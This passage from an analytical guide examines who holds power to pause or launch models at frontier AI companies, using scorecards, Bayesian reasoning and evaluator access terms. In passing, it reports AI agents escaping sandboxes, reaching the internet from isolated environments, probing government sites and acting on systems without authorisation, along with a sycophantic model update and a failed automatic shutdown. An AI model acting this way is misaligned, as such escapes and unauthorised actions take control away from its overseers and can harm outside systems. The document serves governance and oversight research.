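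| Will the company stop if its protections fall short? | 50% | The institute asks Anthropic to restore its pause commitments | Date |
| Can staff safely report breaches? | 90% | 5.7 out of 10 | Question |
| Is there a management committee for risk? | 0% | No such question | Missing information |

SaferAI's 75% score for the Long-Term Benefit Trust is out of date because it rests partly on the advance notice that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. METR's comparison is also out of date. It lists Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development, based on the May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since weakened on this point. It also quotes a promise to "stop development" that Meta has since removed.

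A newer scorecard can also contain outdated entries. The institute reused its 2025 description of Anthropic's structure, in which the trust would eventually elect most of the board. The trust reached that majority in April 2026, before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

SaferAI and the institute assessed staff reporting differently. SaferAI looked for promises in the safety framework, where Anthropic makes several, including anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. The institute compared all of the company's whistleblowing arrangements with international standards on 29 points. These include how the company investigates complaints, an area where even the leading companies score close to zero.

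One of those 29 scores looks doubtful. Anthropic got 0 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although another of the institute's grading sheets records that complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. The graders may have wanted a channel that also covered the chief executive, or they may have overlooked that provision.

SaferAI's 0% for a risk committee means only that Anthropic's policy doesn't mention one. SaferAI gives the same score to a company with no committee and to one that has never written about it. The map should have "unknown" there.

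### What a high score rewards

SaferAI gives OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, the highest score of any company for an advisory committee, although the group can't block a launch. OpenAI gets only 50% on a different criterion, the ability to challenge management. An analyst who saw only the 90% could easily record the group as having a veto.

The same score can also cover two different powers. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver both get 90% for board oversight. Naver's framework gives its board or risk committee the final decision, while OpenAI's lets the board reverse someone else's decision.

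METR uses "present" even more broadly. It finds accountability measures in all twelve policies, including xAI's, whereas the institute's reviewers found that xAI has no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. Both findings can be right, since METR counts an intention to set up any form of internal or external oversight.

The scorecards can also miss a real power. OpenAI agreed with California in October 2025 that its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. SaferAI grades only safety frameworks, so it gives OpenAI no credit for this agreement. The institute's entry on OpenAI's structure mentions only that the committee will keep overseeing safety practices. So the best-documented veto over an OpenAI launch has little or no effect on the company's grades.

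Graders rarely see any of these powers in use. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether commitments exist, not how good they are, and that companies may break them. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share test results. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful. A high score is some evidence that a company has thought about who decides, but a company would be nearly as likely to get one if nobody there had ever tried to stop a training run or launch.

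### The case for scorecards

The makers can reasonably reply that scorecards show what companies could do as well as what they do. SaferAI calculates that a company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%, against a median of 20%. That makes it harder for a company to argue that a risk committee or an outside audit is impractical. But the 75% may only show that promises are easy to make. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five scores highest, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they publish.

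They also argue that public grades push companies to disclose more, because reputation affects hiring and relations with regulators. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which announced the institute's previous edition, Cumming (2025) called five companies' replies to its survey a win for transparency. Five companies replied again in 2026, but xAI stopped replying. Four of the leading developers also weakened their pledges to pause while the grading continued. Public grading seems to be better at getting companies to disclose information than at getting them to keep their commitments.

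Grades are easier to compare over time on some scorecards than on others. The institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition and added two. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest Transparency Index, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy. Part of any fall in a company's score could therefore come from the tougher test.

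SaferAI has the strongest claim to transparent criteria. It publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can find the sentence in dispute. The institute also publishes its evidence, but it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and lets reviewers weight the indicators as they like, so outsiders can't work out why Anthropic got a B rather than a C+.

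The graders have their own interests and disclose some of them. SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which then received the second-highest governance score (38%). Klyman, a Transparency Index researcher, took a job at Google after the team finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

### Reusing a scorecard

An analyst should follow each grade back to the passage behind it and code that passage as usual, because summaries introduce errors. In the institute's grading sheet, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can reverse decisions, but OpenAI's framework gives that power to the full board. The sheet's Google entry numbers the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council as two bodies. The sheet also describes Anthropic's yearly outside review as an improvement on earlier commitments, although SaferAI had found the same review in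 the May 2025 policy.

The institute's survey is an exception, because companies' replies can contain facts they haven't published elsewhere. The institute prints the replies in full, so an analyst can quote the company directly. In one disclosure worth following up, OpenAI said that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". If that is its usual practice, outside testers' final results come too late to affect the decision to let staff use a model, and the map should show this.

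It helps to check the date of the document the graders read, the date they stopped collecting evidence and the date they published. The institute published in July 2026, but its evidence ends on 3 June, so it missed the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July. It also lists Johannes Heidecke as a leader of OpenAI's safety work, which was out of date after that month's reorganisation.

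**A zero can mean "no information" rather than "no".** The institute gives 0 points for the quality of whistleblowing policies when it finds no information, so DeepSeek's average of 0.0 doesn't show that DeepSeek punishes people who complain. The institute's reviewers disagreed about such cases. Some found too little to evaluate, while others noted no reported incidents of retaliation.

Replying to the survey can change a developer's score a great deal. Google doesn't publish a full whistleblowing policy, but it described its arrangements to the institute and averaged 5.6 out of 10. OpenAI, which publishes its policy, averaged 5.4.

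SaferAI's 11% score for Google counts only the company's framework, so it leaves out Google's Launch Review forum, which appears in a separate progress report. The map includes the forum, so the analyst should leave the entry as it is.

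## Testing the map against observed delays, launches and pauses

Scorecards rarely show anyone using their power, but events sometimes do. When a developer halts a training run, delays a launch or goes ahead despite a warning, an analyst can ask which version of the map best predicts that outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training for safety reasons in 2026, but these pauses are weaker evidence about who is in charge than they seem.

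### The procedure

1. Write down rival maps, and estimate how likely each kind of event would be under each one. Do this before looking at what happened, because most outcomes seem predictable afterwards.
2. Choose a period and list every stop and launch in it, including those that don't suit the favoured map.
3. Sort each stop by cause: safety, commerce, engineering or government.
4. Find out who objected before the decision took effect, and what happened to the objection.
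5. Update with Bayes' rule, giving little extra weight to events that share a cause.

A list drawn from headlines will miss less publicized stops. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described that summer's halt as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, had already described an earlier stop. While staff were trying out a model that could work alone for long periods, it got round its sandbox and published its results on GitHub, although it had been told to post them only on Slack. OpenAI paused internal access, added safeguards, and restored limited access several weeks before it published the post. That was a halt to internal use, so Forlini may still be right about training.

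Sorting delays and pauses by cause keeps irrelevant ones out of the test. DeepSeek's R2 was reportedly delayed by an engineering problem, when training on Huawei chips failed. ByteDance paused Seedance 2.0 for commercial reasons after copyright complaints. Such cases can show that someone can hold back a launch, but not whether a safety committee could.

### What to expect under each map

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a written right to halt a release, but it is unclear whether that right would hold in a dispute. Under the "veto map", the committee can enforce a halt even if the chief executive objects, while under the "chief-executive map" it can do so only if the chief executive agrees. The table starts with a 50% probability for each map, and the percentages in its middle columns are guesses.

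| Event | Probability under the veto map | Probability under the chief-executive map | Veto map afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pauses training after a serious incident | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| It doesn't pause after a serious incident | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| The committee objects on the record, and the company holds the launch | 97% | 70% | 58% |
| The committee objects on the record, and the company launches anyway | 3% | 30% | 9% |

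The likelihood ratio for the pause is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6, so even odds become 1.6 to 1, or 62%. The pause is weak evidence because a chief executive whom nobody could overrule would still have good reasons to order one. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause.

The launch over an objection is 10 times as likely under the chief-executive map as under the veto map, which raises the probability of the chief-executive map from 50% to 91%. The event still has a 3% probability under the veto map because the report of the objection could be wrong, or the committee could have withdrawn the objection in private.

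At these values, it would take five independent pauses (1.6⁵ is about 10.5) to balance one launch over an objection. One pause would balance one such launch if an analyst gave the pause more weight (90% against 30%) and the launch less (10% against 30%), so that both ratios were 3. Few people would find both changes reasonable.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI made several separate stops, which press coverage tended to merge into one.

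| What OpenAI stopped | When | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, where runs could execute code or use tools with internet access | From late July, lifted workload by workload | The Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for launch | Two weeks from late July | The Hugging Face incident |
| Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August, lifted workload by workload | Astra might have Critical cyber capability |
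| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Too little evidence that the model would behave as intended |

OpenAI says the two-week halt followed the Hugging Face incident, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, says it began in late July. The finding that Astra might be Critical came on 6 August and became public the next day, so it can't have caused that halt. Only the stop on Astra work that began on 7 August is evidence that the Preparedness Framework can slow development.

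The same check weakens a political explanation. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding "appropriate action", and TechSpot wondered how much this threat had influenced OpenAI. The two-week halt was already under way when Sanders posted about the letter on 10 August, though the letter could have affected the decision to keep the largest run on hold or to announce the slowdown on 18 August.

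OpenAI's explanations also vary. According to Forlini, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In a *Time* interview relayed by Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, Altman attributed the slower pace to research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment". These accounts are compatible if they refer to different stops, so an analyst should match each explanation to a particular stop before looking for contradictions.

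Safety was the stated cause of all four stops, but engineering work probably determined how long some of them lasted. OpenAI described going through its workloads one at a time to see which could safely resume, and said many Astra workloads would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. A long pause may therefore reflect a difficult migration rather than unusual caution by the people in charge.

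A commercial motive for the pause is harder to rule out. OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and a visible pause might have reassured investors. But the pause affected models the company intended to launch, and OpenAI said the work had caused great cost and delay. Outsiders can't measure the delay to Astra because OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date. It designated the model Critical on 1 September and launched it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

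### Who ordered them

OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its announcement of 18 August. The only people it assigned to stop anything were the on-call teams, who can pause a run under the 30-minute alert rule. That power covers only individual runs, so it can't explain a two-week halt across the company's latest models. Somebody more senior must have ordered or approved the halt.

Even the on-call rule changed as reporters repeated it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that an unresolved alert triggers an "automatic pause", which would mean that no person decides whether to pause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the original version, since it describes monitoring that "pages humans who can stop workloads as appropriate".

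Several people spoke about the slowdown. Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters. Michael Dalton, a member of the technical staff, told a security conference that OpenAI had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. None of them said who made the decision, and all three would probably have spoken in much the same way whoever had made it. TechSpot also attributed the closing words of the August announcement to Altman, although OpenAI had published it under the company's name. An analyst relying on that article could easily have recorded Altman as the decision-maker.

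Altman is still the best guess for who can order a company-wide training halt, because the chief executive makes "all final decisions" under OpenAI's framework. But that phrase comes from an appendix about deployments, so this entry should get medium confidence at most.

OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee had insisted on the halt, OpenAI would have had some reason to say so, since a working check on management reassures regulators. Suppose this omission was 60% likely under the veto map and 80% likely under the chief-executive map. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, which lowers the odds on the veto map from 1.6 to 1.2, or a probability of about 55%. Together, the pause and the omission barely favour the veto map.

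### The second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on a search task reached a public chatbot from a test environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and said it was again pausing training of its most capable models. Kahn quotes OpenAI as saying it would not restart training until it had "both validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming" (deliberate attacks on its own system).

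Readers could easily mistake the cause of the pause. OpenAI's incident report linked it to the escape of 20 September, as does TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, suggests a reaction to a different set of incidents, which OpenAI was also disclosing that month.

This incident also tested the power of the on-call teams. Ruiz reports in *Did OpenAI lose control?* that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The August rule allowed up to 30 minutes for the alert and 30 more to investigate, so staff should have stopped the run about an hour after the monitoring system detected the problem. Either the rule failed or nobody received an alert. The on-call teams' right to halt a run can stay on the map at high confidence,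 but confidence that a halt takes effect quickly should drop.

Micah Carroll, OpenAI's "RSI Preparedness Lead", announced on X that inference (running a model) "remains stopped" for the most capable models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Carroll's title is slight evidence that something called Preparedness survived the July reorganisation, but a person who announces a stop may have had no say in it.

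On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The pause lasted 33 days at most. Whoever approved the restart belongs on the map along with whoever ordered the stop. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, is the first place to look for a name or an office.

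Launches continued in the meantime. On 29 September, four days after disclosing the second pause, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", new always-on agents that run on the model. The decision to stop training evidently didn't bind whoever decides on products, so training and launch need separate rows even when one company announces both.

The second pause adds little evidence for the veto map, because a chief executive who had paused in July would very likely pause again after a similar failure. If the second pause was 90% likely under the veto map and 80% likely under the other map, its ratio is about 1.1, and the two pauses together put the veto map at 64%. Counting the second pause as another ratio of 1.6 would wrongly put it at 72%.

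### Anthropic's pause

At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its in-house tests of them, and for several weeks paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most of that training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan's summary that Anthropic "paused training of unreleased models" is broader, so the map should use the narrower description.

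The stops followed incidents in which Claude models acted on real computer systems without authorisation. Anthropic reported three of these incidents on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

These dates change the story the public heard in August. On 14 August Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. When OpenAI announced its slowdown four days later, Axios wrote that OpenAI had blinked first. But some of Anthropic's riskier training was probably already on hold by then, though nobody outside knew. That can be consistent with Anthropic's statement, because stopping some environments isn't the same as pausing a model. An analyst who concluded from the statement that Anthropic had refused to stop would have been mistaken.

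Anthropic's policy requires it to delay only in two scenarios that depend on its competitors, and there is no sign that either applied. The company seems to have stopped voluntarily. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are the most likely to have decided this, but the policy is weak evidence of who made a decision it didn't require. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Nolan about both companies, calling for predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Such decisions are also the hardest to map, because no published rule specifies who makes them.

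### Stops from outside

Anthropic had long said that its Mythos technology was too dangerous for the general public. On 28 May 2026 it announced that better safeguards would let it release comparable models widely within weeks (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026)). It launched one of them, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an order on foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version. According to Perez, the government cited a known way around the safeguards. Anthropic complied but argued that the bypass was narrow, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a filter to block the bypass, and access returned in stages, ending with a global relaunch on 1 July.

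This event is much more informative than any of the pauses because Anthropic objected in public and lost. Suppose a company that disagrees with such an order would withdraw its model 90% of the time if the government could enforce the order, and 5% of the time if it couldn't. A withdrawal is then 18 times as likely if the government could enforce the order, which raises the probability that it could from 50% to about 95%.

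OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request. Perez says the company complied under protest, although the request rested on voluntary agreements and an executive order issued that month had expressly declined to authorise mandatory approval of new models. The government therefore had effective authority over that launch without any clear formal authority. But the delay wasn't independent of the Anthropic directive, which came about two weeks before OpenAI received its request. OpenAI's executives had just seen what could happen to a company's product.

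Astra's delay belongs in a different category. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of it. Officials who didn't want to look like regulators might have said that even if the government had asked OpenAI to wait, but no account of Astra describes such a request.

These government stops are weak evidence about power inside the companies. Anthropic's board, chief executive and trust would all have had to obey the directive, so the withdrawal would have looked the same whoever was in charge.

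### Launches that went ahead despite doubts

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* reported, citing three anonymous sources, that the company's leaders had set the date in advance and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, despite complaints. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

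This launch can't test the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created two weeks later, so it doesn't count as the launch over an objection that would take the chief-executive map to 91%. The complaints were also about time. The newspaper didn't report that the testers had concluded the model was too dangerous, or that any reviewing body had recommended against launching it. The episode is reasonable evidence that the testers had no power to delay the launch, but almost no evidence of what would have happened if they had found a serious danger.

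The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 is better documented because OpenAI described its own decision. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI started withdrawing it after three days. In a post a week after the launch, the company wrote that some expert testers had felt beforehand that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users in small trials had liked the update, so OpenAI launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

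The statement hurt OpenAI and came from people who knew what had happened, so it deserves a high grade. It suggests that the expert testers could only recommend. A ratio of 10 would be too high, because a tester with a veto might not use it over a vague unease. A ratio of 4 gives an 80% probability that they had no veto. Nothing in the account suggests that the objection reached the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee's entry doesn't change.

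In the same post, OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the trial results looked good. The finding about the testers therefore applies to April 2025, and a later launch despite similar doubts would be a new test.

### Agreement hides power

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee can stop a launch is still Zico Kolter's testimony that it twice formally requested a delay and nobody pushed back. Using the table's figures, each request the company honoured has a likelihood ratio of 97 ÷ 70, or about 1.4. If the two requests are independent, together they raise the probability that the veto map is correct from 50% to 66%. The increase is modest, even though the testimony was sworn and concerned real decisions, because the record would be the same if the chief executive had agreed with the committee both times.

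The pauses of 2026 have the same weakness. After agents attack another company, the board, the chief executive and the safety staff probably all want to stop, so an outsider can't tell who made the decision. Power becomes visible when people disagree about whether to stop. A search for evidence should therefore start with disputes, such as a resignation soon after a launch, a court exhibit in which a reviewer says no, or a launch date that moved after a board meeting.

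The *New York Times* described one such dispute, in which two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring but failed to slow the tests before the Hugging Face attack. Even with a likelihood ratio of only 5, because the account comes from a single newspaper, the probability that those employees could only advise rises from 50% to 83%. The two-week halt that followed changed the committee's entry by at most 12 percentage points.

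## Correcting the map for secrecy

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 could serve as a test of the map only because OpenAI announced them. If a reviewer at another company had quietly talked the chief executive out of a launch, no entry in the map would have changed. Such gaps produce opacity bias, systematic error that arises because some facts, people or companies are less visible than others. Reading more sources of the same kind doesn't correct it, because they mostly add detail where the map is already detailed.

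### How the distortions look in a finished map

An analyst can spot most of them from the shape of the map, before checking a single entry.

| Distortion | What the finished map looks like | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Some companies disclose more | OpenAI has many committees and many scandals, while DeepSeek has neither | Don't rank companies by what fills their rows |
| Crises attract coverage | Almost every power that anyone has used dates from November 2023 or the summer of 2026 | Ask how a routine refusal would ever become public |
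| Launches are public events | The launch rows are full and the training rows are blank | Keep a row for halts even if it is empty |
| Formal bodies leave documents | A committee has five entries, and a founder who steers computing power has one | Add rows for budgets, chips and personal influence |
| Analysts read mainly English | Chinese developers have owners but apparently no reviewers | Note which languages the search covered |
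| Old pages stay online | Officers and committees from different years appear to serve together | Date every entry and recheck the old ones |

Disclosure makes a company look both better governed and more scandalous. OpenAI's review group and its sandbox escapes appear on the map because OpenAI publishes a lot, its former directors have testified and reporters follow it closely. A company that published nothing would look the same whether it was careful or reckless.

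How much the absence of public refusals matters depends on how often refusals become public. Suppose that a review body has turned down ten launches, and that each refusal had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the body had never refused a launch, that chance would be 100%. The absence of public refusals therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which lowers the probability that the body refuses launches from 50% to about 37%. If each refusal had a 50% chance of becoming public, the same absence would be nearly conclusive evidence that the body doesn't refuse launches. Google's Launch Review forum and Zhipu's ethics committee have no public refusals, and for both of them 5% seems closer to the truth than 50%.

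Launches also draw attention away from the decisions that led to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including earlier ones about which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor. Drawing on research on institutions, they also warn that organisations sometimes set up committees to look legitimate and then work around them. Such a committee would have a charter, a membership list and several entries on the map, while the executive who actually makes the decision in a conversation might not appear on it at all.

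An analyst who reads Chinese fluently still lacks the inside view of a Chinese developer that a partnership can give. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels the evaluations it lists for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "Partnership" and those for DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement".

### Data that are missing for a reason

Companies choose what to publish, and one with a strong safety committee has more reason to describe its arrangements than one without. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. If a computer lost half of an analyst's files at random, the remaining half would still be a fair sample. Former employees' silence is also not random when exit terms discourage only criticism.

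Suppose an analyst has mapped ten developers. Public evidence shows that four have a body other than the chief executive that can stop a launch and that one does not. The other five are unknown. The analyst wants to know what share of the ten have such a body.

- If none of the five unknowns has one, the share is 4 out of 10, or 40%.
- If all five have one, the share is 9 out of 10, or 90%.

Nothing in the data narrows this range. Dropping the unknowns gives 4 out of 5, or 80%, but this assumes that the companies that didn't publish resemble the ones that did. Counting every unknown as a "no", as some scorecards do with missing information, gives 40%, the bottom of the range.

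The 80% can be badly wrong. If five of the ten companies have such a body and 80% of them disclose it, while 20% of the five without one admit the lack, the analyst would see four "yes" and one "no", although the true share is 50%. The estimate can also be too low, because a cautious lawyer might keep a real veto out of a published framework. If all five silent companies had an unpublished veto, the true share would be 90%.

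The width of the range equals the share of unknowns, so each company the analyst resolves narrows it by ten points. If a court exhibit showed that two of the five unknown companies had no such body, the range would shrink to 40–70%, which would rule out the 80% figure. Resolving one unknown company is therefore more useful than finding a fifth document about OpenAI.

### Corrections

Every blank on the map should be marked "unknown", preferably with the reason and the name of anyone who could fill it. "No public rule found", "regulator may know" and "the company removed this" call for different follow-ups. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good model because it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

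Each entry also needs the date the rule or event applied and the date the analyst last checked it. A rule from April 2025 that someone rechecked last week deserves more trust than one nobody has checked since.

Where the evidence doesn't settle who prevails, the analyst should keep two rival maps, such as the veto map and the chief-executive map for OpenAI. Under both maps, the Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch when Altman agrees, so the analyst can state that plainly and give two answers only where the maps differ. The analyst should also list, next to each map, the event that would count most against it. For the veto map, that is a launch over the committee's recorded objection.

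Confidence belongs to each link, because one grade for a whole chain hides where it might break. Take the claim that a monitoring alert would stop a dangerous training run for as long as necessary. With invented numbers:

| Link | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects the problem | 90% |
| The alert reaches the staff on call | 80% |
| They stop the run | 90% |
| Senior leaders keep it stopped | 60% |

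All four links have to hold, so the claim can't be more probable than its weakest link, at 60%, and the 80% average is meaningless here. If the links are independent, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 39%. It could be as low as 20% if failures never overlap. An analyst who has excellent evidence for the first three links should spend the remaining time on the fourth. The easy part can also fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September.

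### Evaluators with inside access

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and publish some of what they find. They could fill some gaps in the map, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as able to "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed". How much they can publish depends on their terms with the developer.

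Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The company withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR can still disclose what access it had and whether it thought a removal was justified.

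The date of the agreement behind a report matters as much as the date of the report. METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October, five days after this announcement, but under older terms that let Anthropic block it. Anthropic removed nothing from that review. For the assessment METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An analyst who assumed that the October announcement governed both documents would have misjudged both.

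Even so, access produced a disagreement, which public documents rarely contain. Anthropic concluded in its August report that its models hadn't crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had crossed that threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on such reports, so METR's view had no formal force. On the map, METR belongs under "receive information" and "recommend".

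The private version of the August report also expressed more doubt than the public one. The public version said that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Public statements about who decides may omit similar qualifications, which is a reason to avoid "high" confidence when a company's summary is the only source.

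OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they work under protocols that include publication and disclosure periods, so findings may arrive late. OpenAI can also ask for redactions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, with the right to publicly explain the limits of its work.

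The most important rule in Apollo's terms for an authority map covers information from conversations with employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can establish test results independently, but finding out who ordered a run stopped usually requires asking someone. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which would at least let the map replace a blank with "unknown" and give the reason.

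| Evaluator | What it may report | What may keep decision rights out |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and how safeguards work, without a company veto | Anthropic decides what fits the redaction categories; legal advice is off limits |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Methods, conclusions and what it couldn't assess | Staff conversations need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
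| Transluce at OpenAI | Findings on released models, and which access requests OpenAI declined | It can't publish results on internal-only models |

None of these arrangements focuses on decision rights, but none clearly forbids reporting them. METR has the best chance of naming who ordered a halt at Anthropic, because the excluded categories there don't obviously cover that information. At OpenAI, METR is due to study the largest reinforcement learning run to date. The run's records might show when any stops and restarts happened, but not necessarily who ordered them.

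Under Transluce's terms, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The map can therefore already list the committee's power to receive information in this pilot with high confidence, on evidence from Transluce rather than OpenAI. The terms are not evidence that the committee can act on the findings.

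NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers have criticised the programme for falling well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators' incentives need grading too. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, but both need the company's goodwill to be invited back. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish the evidence behind their conclusions, partly so that outsiders can tell which ones are too friendly. The same test works for governance, where "the committee refused one launch in March and the refusal held" would change an entry on the map far more than "we found the approval process adequate".

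Embedded evaluators will also worsen the first distortion in the table for a while. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers outside such exercises will have fewer documented failures and fewer documented safeguards, and some readers will take the shorter list of failures as a good sign.

### The case for secrecy

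Companies have serious reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of the company's computing and training are commercially sensitive. When a House of Commons committee asked for the redacted parts of METR's November report, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on the grounds that they could speed up other developers, but conceded that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

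Another argument for secrecy is that it protects candour. A junior reviewer may not raise an objection if they expect to read it in the newspaper, and executives may move their real deliberations into phone calls that leave no record. Companies already protect legal advice for much the same reason.

These arguments are strong for test methods, training details and drafts, but much weaker for decision rights. Knowing that a committee can refuse a launch, or that the chief executive can overrule the committee, doesn't help a rival train a better model. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this point about their proposed governance maps, and would let a company classify the contents of a decision record but not its existence.

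Competitors could infer from the date of a halt when a training run was under way, and naming the engineer who can stop a run could attract hackers or blackmail. A company could deal with both risks by listing junior staff by position rather than name and reporting halts and overrides as yearly totals. Rules about who can stop a run or a launch don't change with each model, so they could be public now. Anthropic said it made its November redactions because the information could accelerate other developers, but that reason wouldn't justify withholding these rules.
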